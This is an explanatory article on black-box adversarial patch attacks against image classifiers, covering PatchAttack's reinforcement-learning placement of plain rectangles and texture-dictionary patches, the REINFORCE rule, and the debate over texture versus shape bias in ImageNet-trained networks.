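# Adversarial patches chosen by reinforcement learning from texture dictionaries

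## How patch attacks and learned search policies work

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker replaces to make an image recognition system err, with no limit on how much the pixels change. It is a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to change a model's output. Most adversarial examples change the whole image too slightly for a person to notice, while a patch makes a visible change to a small part of it.

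The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photo, the classifier's output changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, though the banana was still in plain view. Researchers have since applied patches to other kinds of models. *InfraPatch* (2026) tests whether a grayscale patch can cause the same false interpretation in vision-language models for infrared images across classification, text generation and question answering.

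### Scores and regions

An image classifier gives a picture one score for each class on a fixed list and labels it with the highest-scoring class. The network's last step, called softmax, makes every score positive and makes the scores add up to 1, so people loosely read them as probabilities. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the photo collection that most patch-attack experiments use, choose among 1,000 classes. An attacker cares about two scores, y for the true class and y′ for the wrong class the attacker wants the classifier to choose.

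A patch attack picks a region E of the picture x. Pixels inside E take new values T, and pixels outside keep their old ones:

g(x) at pixel (u, v) = T(u, v) if (u, v) lies in E, and x(u, v) otherwise.

This is, in essence, the formulation of Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, where a reinforcement-learning agent places textured patches. T can be flat gray, a single colour or a crop from some other picture, and E can consist of several separate rectangles. The only constraint is that E stays small. (The faint, image-wide attacks have the reverse constraint: every pixel may change, but none by more than some small amount ε.)

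The best E depends on both the picture and the classifier, so the attacker has to search for it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports that early attacks treated position as if it mattered little, putting the patch in a fixed corner or on the centre of the object, and that only later work optimised position together with pattern.

A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it only has to lower the score of the true class y until another class scores highest. Covering up the banana may be enough. A targeted attack has to make one chosen wrong class score highest, so if that class is "toaster", the patch has to supply evidence of a toaster.

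The sticker on the table was also a universal patch, meaning one that should work on any picture. Brown and colleagues trained it to maximise

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where A pastes the patch p into picture x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, and ŷ is the target class. The E here is an average over random pictures, locations and transformations, not the region from before. An image-specific patch drops that average. The attacker holds one picture fixed and looks for a placement and a pattern that work on it, and nobody minds if the result fails everywhere else.

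Universal patches plausibly need more area than image-specific ones. Brown and colleagues remark that their patches had to be much larger than a non-targeted attack on a single image requires, and they cite a result in which changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 image (0.1% of it) fooled a classifier on most images. That comparison changes several things at once, including the target and the attacker's access to the model, so it does not isolate the effect of universality on patch size. A universal patch needs no further search once it exists, while an image-specific patch needs a new search for every image. From here on, "patch" means an image-specific patch unless preceded by "universal".

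### What the attacker can see

Brown and colleagues' attack was white-box. They had the classifier's weights, so they could compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change each score. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of an online image-recognition service can. The model under attack is called the victim model, and a query is one input sent to it, with the scores it returns.

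NIST further divides query-based attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the final label. If a patch lowers y from 0.999 to 0.99 without changing the label, a decision-based attacker learns almost nothing, but a score-based attacker learns that this spot is better than the last one. PatchAttack is score-based, and its learning method depends on small differences like this.

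An attacker can avoid queries by training a patch with gradients on a surrogate model they own and hoping that it also fools the victim. This works unevenly. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a third-party phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

### Counting success, area and queries

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the victim makes the intended error. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, computes it only over images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Yang and colleagues instead report accuracy after attack, the share of all test images that the victim still gets right. It is easy to convert between the two. If a classifier gets 750 of 1,000 images right before the attack and 15 after it, the accuracy after attack is 1.5% and the success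 rate is 735 out of 750, or 98%. For targeted attacks, Yang and colleagues report the share of images that receive the target label, which should be near zero before the attack.

A success rate alone doesn't say much, because papers attach different conditions to the word "success". Mahmood and Rathbun give the example of two attacks on the same classifier, Inception v3. One of them, Square Attack, reported 92.2%, and the other, ZO-ADMM, reported a higher figure. But Square Attack counted an image only if the total change stayed under a fixed size, and ZO-ADMM had no such limit. Their survey lists PatchAttack as having no limit on queries either, although Yang and colleagues did stop at 10,000 queries per image for non-targeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. (Papers also differ in how they count queries.)

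A patch attack's success rate should be reported with its patch area and query count. Patch area is the share of the image's pixels that the patches cover. On a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, 4% is a square about 45 pixels on a side. Query count is the number of inputs the attacker sends to the victim model for one image, usually averaged over many images. NIST identifies reducing this number as the main challenge for black-box attacks. A commercial service may charge for every query, and thousands of nearly identical images from one account are easy to spot.

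Larger patches cover more of the image but usually need fewer queries. A large patch hides more of the object and has room for more misleading texture, so more placements work and the search finds one sooner. Yang and colleagues ran the same targeted attack on the classifier ResNet50 with patch sizes of 2%, 4% and 10% of the image, using up to ten patches per image. As patch size increased, the average covered area rose from 7.80% to 9.97% to 15.36%, while the average query count fell from 15,728 to 8,643 to 3,747. The attacker can therefore cut the queries by about three quarters by covering about twice as much of the image, so reporting only one of these numbers can make an attack look better than it is.

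### A policy that learns from scores

The simplest search draws placements at random and keeps the best, which is roughly how the early random sampling of plain patches worked. This leaves most of the information in the victim model's outputs unused. Gradient descent would use it better, but a black-box attacker has no access to the victim's gradients. Position is also hard to optimize with gradients because, as *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random-search attack, points out, it is a discrete variable.

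Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. The attacker builds an agent with a policy, which is a probability distribution over the available choices, such as where to put the patch. The agent draws a choice from the policy. The attacker then pastes in the patch, sends the picture to the victim, and uses the returned scores to compute a reward, a number that the agent learns to raise. After a small update to the policy, the agent draws again. Only the policy needs a gradient, and the attacker has full access to the policy.

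Yang and colleagues use the reward r = ln(1 − y) for non-targeted attacks and r = ln y′ for targeted ones, and one of their attacks adds a penalty on area. The logarithm matters early in a search, when the victim model is nearly certain, because it turns small changes in probability into large changes in reward. Lowering y from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the non-targeted reward from −6.9 to −4.6. But a higher reward doesn't guarantee success. A patch that lowers y to 0.4 changes the label only if another class scores above 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 could be spread over hundreds of classes.

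The learning rule is REINFORCE, which Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, credit to Williams (1992). In Yang and colleagues' notation the agent minimises the loss

L = −r · ln P,

where P is the probability that the policy gave to the choice it drew. When r is positive, a step of gradient descent on L raises P, and the size of the step is proportional to r. When r is negative, the step lowers P.

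Patch rewards are logarithms of numbers below 1, so they are always negative. Applied as is, the REINFORCE rule therefore lowers the probability of every choice the agent tries, including good ones. It still works on average because it lowers the probability of bad choices more. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) identifies noise as the usual weakness of REINFORCE, since the gradient estimate is right on average but varies so much between samples that learning can be slow.

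The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a typical reward, before each update, so that the loss becomes −(r − b) · ln P. Choices that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. The subtraction introduces no bias as long as b does not depend on the choice drawn, because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average effect of b on the update zero. Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline in all their agents.

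### Two positions, worked through

Suppose a patch can go in only two positions, and the policy starts at probability 0.5 for each. With the patch in the first position the victim gives the true class a score of 0.9. With the patch in the second, the score is 0.4. The rewards are

ln(1 − 0.9) = −2.30 and ln(1 − 0.4) = −0.51,

so the second position is better. Their mean, −1.41, serves as the baseline, which leaves −0.90 for the first position and +0.90 for the second.

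The policy stores one preference number per position, both starting at zero, and softmax turns them into probabilities. With learning rate 1, the rule changes the drawn position's preference by (r − b)(1 − P) and the other preference by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the agent draws the second position, its preference rises by 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the other falls by 0.45, which opens a gap of 0.90. The probability of the better position becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.90)), or about 0.71. If the agent draws the first position instead, r − b is negative, so that position's preference falls by 0.45 and the other rises by 0.45, which again gives 0.71.

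Without the baseline the luck of the draw matters a great deal. A draw of the bad position opens a gap of 2.30 and sends the better one to 0.91. A draw of the good position lowers its own probability, from 0.5 to 0.38. The average gap over the two cases is (2.30 − 0.51) / 2 = 0.90, exactly as before, so the baseline has left the average step alone and removed the scatter around it. (It removes all of the scatter only because there are two equally likely choices and b is their true mean. A real agent would have to estimate b, for instance from the rewards it has seen so far.)

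Mei and colleagues proved that this kind of update, even with a constant learning rate, eventually puts all its probability on the best choice if no two choices have the same average reward. In their analysis, the noise bound scales with the square of the reward range, which the baseline shrinks. In the example, the largest reward falls in size from 2.30 to 0.90, which cuts the bound by a factor of about 6.6. But a baseline can also hurt. In their simulations with ten choices, the running-average baseline did worse than none when the best choice started out very unlikely, because the average settled near the reward of a mediocre choice and the best one gained little when it was finally picked. Average rewards in those simulations were positive, though, and the case for a baseline is probably stronger with the negative rewards of a patch attack.

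Choosing between two positions doesn't require a policy, because the victim should return the same scores for the same picture each time, so two queries would show which position is better. But a 45-pixel square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 180 × 180 = 32,400 places, before considering what to paint on it. With 10,000 queries per image, an agent that kept a table with one preference per place could not try even a third of them. Yang and colleagues' agent therefore chooses one coordinate at a time, using a small recurrent network that takes the earlier choices into account. P is then the product of the probabilities of these choices, and a single reward at the end trains all the steps. What the agent learns about one row can carry over to other placements in that row. The convergence proof does not cover this kind of network, so experiments are needed to show whether such an agent finds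 good patches in fewer queries than plain sampling.

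## Plain rectangles placed by an agent: the Monochrome Patch Attack

The Monochrome Patch Attack (MPA) is the simpler of PatchAttack's two attacks. An agent places a few single-colour rectangles on a picture and learns from the victim model's scores which placements are most effective. The rectangles go back to earlier work that had no agent and a different purpose. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) measured how robust classifiers are to changes that should not affect the label, such as different lighting or an object in the way. In one experiment, they used three rectangles to blank out parts of each picture given to VGG-Face, a network that names the person in a photo.

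### A random walk over rectangles

Two opposite corners fix a rectangle, and each corner has two coordinates, so three rectangles come to twelve numbers. Call one choice of these numbers θ. Fawzi and Frossard were looking for choices that confuse the classifier while covering little of the picture, so they gave each choice a weight

w(θ) = (1 − y) · exp(−A/σ²),

where y is the score of the true class after the rectangles go on, A is the number of covered pixels and σ is a constant. The first factor grows as the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls. The second shrinks as the rectangles grow.

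To find choices with a high weight they used the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each choice in proportion to its weight. From the current θ, the attacker makes a candidate θ′ by adding a little random noise to the coordinates, queries the classifier, and moves to the candidate with probability

min(1, w(θ′) / w(θ)).

Otherwise the walk stays where it is and the attacker makes a new candidate. (The general rule, Metropolis-Hastings, adds a correction for noise that favours one direction. Gaussian noise doesn't, so the correction cancels.)

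Suppose σ² is 2,000 pixels. The current rectangles cover 2,000 pixels and leave y at 0.9, so their weight is 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.037. A candidate covers 3,000 pixels and lowers y to 0.8, so its weight is 0.2 × e^(−1.5) = 0.045. The candidate weighs more, so the walk always moves to it. The walk would accept the reverse move with probability 0.037 / 0.045, or about 82%. Accepting some moves to a lower weight lets the walk leave an arrangement that is better than its neighbors but not very good.

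After 1,000 steps per picture, Fawzi and Frossard had fairly small boxes that changed the name VGG-Face gave, in one case from Daniel Craig to Anna Gunn. Many of these boxes sat on the nose. They displayed only samples in which the name had changed, so their pictures show that such boxes exist, and not how common they are. (They report σ = 2,000, which is hard to square with small boxes. Covering an entire 224 × 224 picture would then lower the weight by only about 1%. Perhaps 2,000 was the value of σ².)

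Yang and colleagues named this method the Hastings Patch Attack (HPA) and used it as their baseline on ImageNet. Their version draws as many samples as the query budget allows and keeps the best one. This use of the algorithm is slightly awkward because a Metropolis walk is designed for sampling, not optimisation, and keeps visiting mediocre choices for as long as it runs. Each step also depends only on the current position.

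### Twelve draws and one reward

MPA also uses rectangles, but it chooses them with a policy instead of the walk. The search space has 4C dimensions for C rectangles. Yang and colleagues used three rectangles, so the agent makes twelve choices in a row. Each coordinate can take 224 values on a 224 × 224 picture, which gives about 10^28 possible sequences.

The recurrent network that draws the coordinates one after another is an LSTM, a type with an internal memory, followed by one fully connected layer. After the twelfth draw the attacker sets all pixels inside the three rectangles to zero, which on a normalised image means gray, and sends the picture to the victim. The reward combines the usual logarithm of a score with a penalty on the covered area:

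r = ln(1 − y) − A/σ² for a non-targeted attack,
r = ln y′ − A/σ² for a targeted attack.

The non-targeted reward is the logarithm of Fawzi and Frossard's weight. With the same σ, HPA and MPA would therefore rank any two sets of rectangles the same way and differ only in how they search. In MPA, the policy-gradient rule lets earlier queries influence later ones.

Yang and colleagues also built a version in which the agent chooses the colour. It draws three more numbers per rectangle, for red, green and blue, making 21 choices instead of 12.

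### The price of a pixel

The constant σ sets the trade-off between the attacker's confidence and the patch area. Adding σ² pixels lowers the reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises ln(1 − y) by more than 1.

Take a rectangle that covers 1,000 pixels (2% of the picture) and leaves y at 0.6, and another that covers 3,000 pixels and leaves y at 0.1. The small rectangle fails, since the true class still holds more than half of the total probability. The large one almost certainly succeeds. With σ² = 2,000, the rewards are

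small: ln 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.42, and large: ln 0.9 − 1.5 = −1.61,

so the agent learns to place the rectangle that fails. With σ² = 4,000 they become −1.17 and −0.86, and the large rectangle wins. If σ is too small, then, the agent ends up with tiny, useless patches.

A large σ affects non-targeted and targeted attacks differently. In a non-targeted attack ln(1 − y) can never exceed zero, so once y is down to 0.1 the scores can add only 0.11 to the reward. Nearly all further improvement has to come from shrinking the rectangles, even when σ is large. In a targeted attack the scores can add much more. Raising the target class's probability from one in a million to 0.5 adds 13.1 to the reward. At σ² = 4,000 that would offset the penalty for covering 52,000 pixels, which is more than the whole picture has. A penalty that works well for non-targeted attacks may therefore do very little in targeted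 ones.

Yang and colleagues do not report which σ they used, or whether it was the same for HPA and MPA, so the areas the two attacks cover may not be directly comparable.

### Less area, about the same number of queries

The non-targeted test used 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and allowed 10,000 queries per image. Before the attack, ResNet50 classified 72.8% of the images correctly. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results on this network, including those from an appendix experiment in which HPA could also choose colours.

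| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Average patch area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPA, gray | 0.40% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| HPA, coloured | 0.20% | 16.88% | 10,000 |
| MPA, gray | 0.00% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| MPA, coloured | 0.00% | 5.41% | 9,681 |

All four attacks fool the classifier on practically every image, but they differ in how much of the image they cover. The gray MPA patches have the same total area as a square 57 pixels wide, compared with 95 pixels for gray HPA. MPA also needed less area on DenseNet121, ResNeXt50 and MobileNet-V2, where coloured MPA covered 4% to 6% of the image and HPA covered 17% to 20%.

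Colour explains little of this reduction in area. It reduced the area of either attack by about one percentage point, while switching from the walk to the agent reduced it by more than eleven. Unless the two attacks used very different values of σ, the reduction comes from the learned policy.

However, MPA used about 97% of the query budget, largely because of its stopping rule. Yang and colleagues end training when the reward has nearly stopped changing over three consecutive iterations, even if the label flipped earlier. (They state the rule in terms of ln r, but r is negative and has no real logarithm, so they presumably mean r itself.) The agent may well find a successful patch early and then use thousands of queries to shrink it. We therefore can't tell from the query count how soon the first success came, which is what matters to an attacker who only needs a wrong label.

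A re-run by other researchers supports the finding on area. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both attacks in the harder, decision-based setting. Because HPA and MPA need scores to run, they gave the predicted class a made-up high score and every other class a low one. On ResNet-152, HPA covered 28.5% of the image and MPA 14.1%, and each succeeded about 99% of the time. MPA also covered less than half as much as HPA on a vision transformer and on a network built from simple fully connected layers. MPA again used all or nearly all of its budget of 10,000 queries.

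Plain rectangles can succeed with fewer queries. Chen and colleagues' own attack, DevoPatch, describes each rectangle by two corners. It recombines a small population of rectangles and keeps a new one if it fools the victim model with less area. When they filled the rectangle with one fixed colour, it fooled ResNet-152 on at least 99.9% of the images, covered 13.5% to 15.3% of the picture and took about 1,300 to 1,400 queries. That is roughly MPA's area with a seventh of the queries. Part of the gap may come from how queries are counted, since DevoPatch's count stops at the query that produced the smallest patch, whereas MPA's includes every query it used.

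### Why plain patches rarely hit a target

Targeted attacks mostly failed. With up to 50,000 queries per image, coloured MPA made ResNet50 output the chosen label on 25.9% of the images, covering 18.45% of the picture on average. Gray HPA reached 23.2% but covered 71.54%, which leaves so little of the original photo that Yang and colleagues do not count it as a successful attack. Success rates on the other three networks were similar, between 21% and 28%.

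Their explanation is that single-colour patches remove information from an image but add none, and a targeted attack needs to add some. The limit probably does lie in the patches rather than the search, because three very different search methods did poorly and are unlikely to have failed for the same search-related reason. MPA used only 28,361 queries on average, so if that average covers all 1,000 images, some of its failed attacks must have stopped with queries to spare, perhaps because the policy had settled on a bad placement. But HPA, which searches differently, always used all 50,000 queries and did no better. Its success rate rose only from 23.2% to 24.8% when Yang and colleagues gave it a choice of colours. Chen and colleagues' evolutionary search with fixed colours also had almost no success in targeted attacks.

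However, the plain rectangles probably do more than hide parts of the image. They raised the share of images that ResNet50 gave the target label from 0.1% to about a quarter. Hiding could explain some of this increase. If a patch covers the dog in a photo of a dog on a sofa, the model may choose "sofa". But it would be surprising if a quarter of the target labels already matched something else in the picture.

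Research on blanked-out images gives a more direct reason to think that plain patches do more than hide what is beneath them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) painted 16 × 16 pixel squares of ImageNet photos black and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. With half of the picture blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first, which shouldn't happen if black squares only hide things. They also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate tiles, so they could leave tiles out instead of painting them black. Its predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

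The comparison is imperfect because the two networks differ in more than how they handle missing pixels. But retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with missing squares reduced the problem, which also suggests that the black paint caused it. The effect is probably weaker for MPA's patches, because three rectangles look far less like a crossword than many scattered squares do.

Colour alone can also give a classifier evidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, warns that filling pixels with their mean value, or any fixed value, may add information, and MPA's gray is one such value. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of classifiers that often mistake a prairie grouse for a black grouse when parts of the photo are blacked out.

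So a plain rectangle provides evidence only for the few classes associated with flat colour and straight edges. An attacker might succeed with "crossword puzzle" or "black grouse" as the target, but the rectangle provides almost no evidence for "lionfish". If that is right, MPA's targeted success should be concentrated in a small set of target classes. Yang and colleagues report only the average over all targets, so their results don't show whether it is.

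## How the texture dictionary is built

PatchAttack's second attack, the Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA), fills its patches with patterns that serve as evidence for a chosen class. Choosing each pixel separately would require a large search, since a 45 × 45 pixel patch has 6,075 colour values. Yang and colleagues avoid this search by preparing 30 texture images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before the attack starts. To fill a patch, the agent only has to choose one of the class's 30 images and where to crop it.

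The attacker builds the dictionary by describing the texture of many photos of a class in numbers, ignoring the parts of each photo that don't matter for the class, grouping similar descriptions, and generating one new image per group. This step uses the attacker's own copy of VGG19, a classifier with public weights, so it requires no queries to the victim model.

### Describing a texture without its layout

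The numerical description comes from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. A layer of VGG19 consists of many channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern, such as an orange area or a vertical edge. Every channel gives one response per position in the picture. With one row per channel and one column per position, the responses form a matrix F, and the Gram matrix G is

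G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk,

where k runs over the positions. For each pair of channels, G measures how strongly the two respond in the same places.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for orange and one for vertical edges, and only three positions:

F = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]].

Position one is orange, position two has an edge, and position three has both. Multiplying the orange channel by itself at each position and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Doing the same for the edge channel gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and multiplying orange by edge gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. So G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

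Moving the third position to the front gives F = [[1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]]. The sums contain the same terms in a different order, so G is still [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. But if both channels respond at the first two positions and neither at the third, G becomes [[2, 2], [2, 2]], although each channel is as active as before. The matrix therefore records that orange and edges occur together, as on a tiger's coat, but not where in the picture they do. This suits textures such as a lawn, which look statistically the same everywhere, so swapping two pieces doesn't change the texture.

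Some layout does survive, because each position in a deeper layer summarises a window of the original picture. The arrangement inside the window affects which channels respond. Yang and colleagues take one Gram matrix from each of the first four of VGG19's five blocks of layers, in each case from the block's second layer:

| Block | Channels | Window per position (pixels) | Entries in Gram matrix |
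|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5 × 5 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 128 | 14 × 14 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 256 | 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 512 | 84 × 84 | 262,144 |

When Gatys and colleagues applied their method to an ordinary photo instead of a texture, the result kept small pieces of the scene intact but scrambled their arrangement. The pieces were larger when the method used more network layers. An 84-pixel window is wider than a patch covering 4% of the picture, so a "texture" cropped from the dictionary could well contain something like an eye or a fin, not just a surface pattern.

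The four matrices, flattened and joined end to end, give a vector of 348,160 numbers, more than twice as many as the photo has (224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528). Nearly half of them are duplicates because G_ij = G_ji, and much of the rest is probably redundant too. Gatys and colleagues cut a texture model from about 852,000 numbers to about 10,000 with little visible loss.

### Leaving out the background

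A photo of a lionfish also shows water and coral, and a Gram matrix of the whole photo would mix the textures of all three. Yang and colleagues therefore mask each photo before computing its matrices, using Grad-CAM, which finds the regions that raise a classifier's score for a class. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how much each channel in a late layer contributes to the class score, then sums the channels' response maps, weighted by those contributions, into a coarse heat map of the photo. Yang and colleagues compute this map from the fifth block of VGG19, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and keep only the region above 0.8.

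They argue that masking makes the textures more meaningful and should help them work better across different networks. Both claims are plausible, but they did not test a dictionary built without the mask. The heat map shows whatever raises VGG19's score, which isn't always the object. If VGG19 recognises snowmobiles partly by the snow around them, some snow will end up in the snowmobile textures. This may even help the attacker if the victim model relies on snow too.

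### From photos to 30,000 textures

Each class now has one vector per photo, and the k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into 30 clusters. It starts with 30 centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photos per class, so if Yang and colleagues used them all, a cluster holds about 43 photos on average. Averaging removes the peculiarities of single photos, and having 30 centres keeps some of the variety among the photos in a class.

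The 30 textures may not all look different to people. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) clustered the Gram matrices of 5,640 texture photos that people had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped" and "woven". Identifying one of 47 equally common categories takes about 5.5 bits. Knowing a photo's cluster provided at most about 2.7 bits, even with the best of twelve networks, which is roughly like narrowing 47 candidates down to seven. This figure doesn't carry over directly to the attack, because the study used a different clustering algorithm and clustered across categories rather than within one class. The attack only needs textures that change the victim model's scores, whether or not people can tell them apart.

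The last step turns each cluster centre back into a picture. Yang and colleagues start from random noise t, compute its Gram vector G_t, and change the pixels to reduce

L = λ · (Ḡ − G_t)²,

where Ḡ is the cluster centre and λ is a constant, set to one million. They run 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They also replace VGG19's max pooling, which passes on only the largest of four neighbouring responses, with average pooling. Gatys and colleagues had found that this gives slightly cleaner textures.

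Gatys and colleagues found that the synthesis fails if VGG19 has random weights instead of trained ones, and that matching only the lowest layer produces little more than coloured noise. They also report some failures on very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls, so the dictionary's textures may be worse for some man-made classes than for animals.

The full dictionary holds 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 textures and takes 300 million optimisation steps to build. An attacker targeting a single class needs only 30 textures and 300,000 steps. The query counts that Yang and colleagues report leave out this work, which is reasonable because it does not involve the victim model and the attacker can reuse the textures on any number of pictures.

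### Why class textures fool classifiers

Gatys and colleagues found that a texture description contains most of what a classifier needs. They trained a linear classifier on Gram matrices from VGG19's last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 88.6% for VGG19 itself.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, got a similar result with a different method. Their BagNet, a modified ResNet-50, classifies a picture by the small local features in it, regardless of their order. With features of 33 × 33 pixels, it reached 87.6% on the same top-five measure. Such a feature covers about 2% of the picture, the size of TPA's smallest patches. If a classifier works by adding up local evidence, a small region with strong evidence for "lionfish" can outweigh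 a dog that fills most of the photo.

Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made the pictures with style transfer, which also matches Gram matrices. When they gave a cat the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. They tested 1,280 such pictures and counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time and VGG-16's 82.8%.

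This is the usual explanation for why textured patches work, and Yang and colleagues rely on it too, but recent work has weakened it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the elephant skin also added colour and bits of contour, and covered the background as well as the cat. They removed one kind of information at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. They conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, meaning parts and contours a few dozen pixels across. As they acknowledge, shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which may account for some of the drop.

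Older and newer models also differ on the 6 × 6 test. People kept 76% of their accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) 65%, and the vision transformer Swin 71%. The transformer from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, kept 76%, the same as people.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, built a cleaner set of shape-only and texture-only pictures. They measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. The large pretrained models OpenCLIP and DINOv2 favoured shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), however, reports that standard vision encoders still mostly follow texture, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. Its test again gives one class's shape another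 class's texture, so some of the same objections probably apply.

The dispute matters less for patch attacks than it may seem. Yang and colleagues made their textures from Gram matrices, so the dictionary probably also contains the local shape that Burgert and colleagues consider decisive. And a targeted patch only needs the classifier to respond to texture, not to prefer it to shape. On Kim and colleagues' texture-only pictures, networks trained on ImageNet chose the right label out of all 1,000 classes 63% of the time on average, compared with 46% on the shape-only pictures. Kim and colleagues chose classes with distinctive patterns, such as strawberry and brain coral, so the texture figure would be lower for classes without them, such as iPod. TPA also fooled a network trained to rely on shape about as easily as an ordinary one.

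The newest models may be harder to attack. CLIP's transformer lost only about 5% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away fine texture, which suggests that a textured patch would affect it less. But Yang and colleagues tested TPA only on convolutional networks.

### A dictionary of white-box patches

An attacker who has VGG19 could also skip textures and train patches directly with its gradients, as Brown and colleagues did for their "toaster" sticker. Yang and colleagues tried this by training one universal patch per class on VGG19, each covering 8.95% of the picture, and pasting the patches onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

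On VGG19 itself the patches worked almost perfectly. Accuracy fell to 0.2%, and 98.2% of the pictures received the target label. On the four other networks they mostly failed:

| Victim model | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a white-box patch | Pictures given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 1.7% |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 0.1% |
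| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the white-box patches overfit to VGG19 and that the texture dictionary is the better design. The overfitting is clear from the numbers, and it makes sense because gradient descent can exploit any quirk of the one network it trains on, while a texture has to resemble real photos of the class, which other classifiers have also learned from.

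But the comparison with TPA is uneven. Yang and colleagues describe no search for the white-box patches and give no query counts, so they apparently pasted each patch without using any feedback from the victim model. In a targeted attack, TPA can use up to 50,000 queries per image to try different positions, textures and crops, and it can add up to ten patches.

Position alone can make a large difference. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* tested ready-made patches at positions across each ImageNet validation picture. A 50 × 50 pixel patch trained for the class "plate" made ResNet-50 err on 39% of pictures when placed at random, and on 84% when placed at the best position for each picture. Shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, it still succeeded at some position on 69% of pictures. With such a search, the white-box patches would probably have lowered accuracy much further.

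It is harder to say whether search would also improve the white-box patches' targeted success, since those figures count any wrong label. Their targeted success rate is near zero, but TPA needs thousands of queries on average to hit a target, so its first attempts presumably fail most of the time too. The fair test would give the agent the white-box patches instead of the textures, with the same query budget. Yang and colleagues didn't run it, so their experiment shows that white-box patches transfer badly when pasted without a search, but not how much better textures are under an equal search.

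### Cutting patches out of real photos

A year before PatchAttack, *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) took patches directly from photos of the target class instead of synthesizing them. It dealt with a different kind of attack, which changes the whole picture slightly and uses only the victim model's top label. Such attacks often start from a picture that already has the target label and move it step by step towards the original, so a better starting point saves queries.

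To make a starting point, they computed a saliency map (a map of the pixels that matter most for the label) on a surrogate model, smoothed it into solid regions, and cut those regions out. They then scaled and shifted the cut-outs at random and blended them into the picture under attack. They made 50 candidates for each picture and tried them on the victim model, closest to the original first, until it returned the target label. This usually took no more than ten queries, and it produced a starting point for all 1,000 test pictures. The whole attack, including the later refinement, took a median of 1,028 queries, down from 5,485 when it started from the closest full photo of the target class. The new starting points alone lowered the median to 1,541, and retuning the attack's settings accounted for the rest, about 12% of the reduction.

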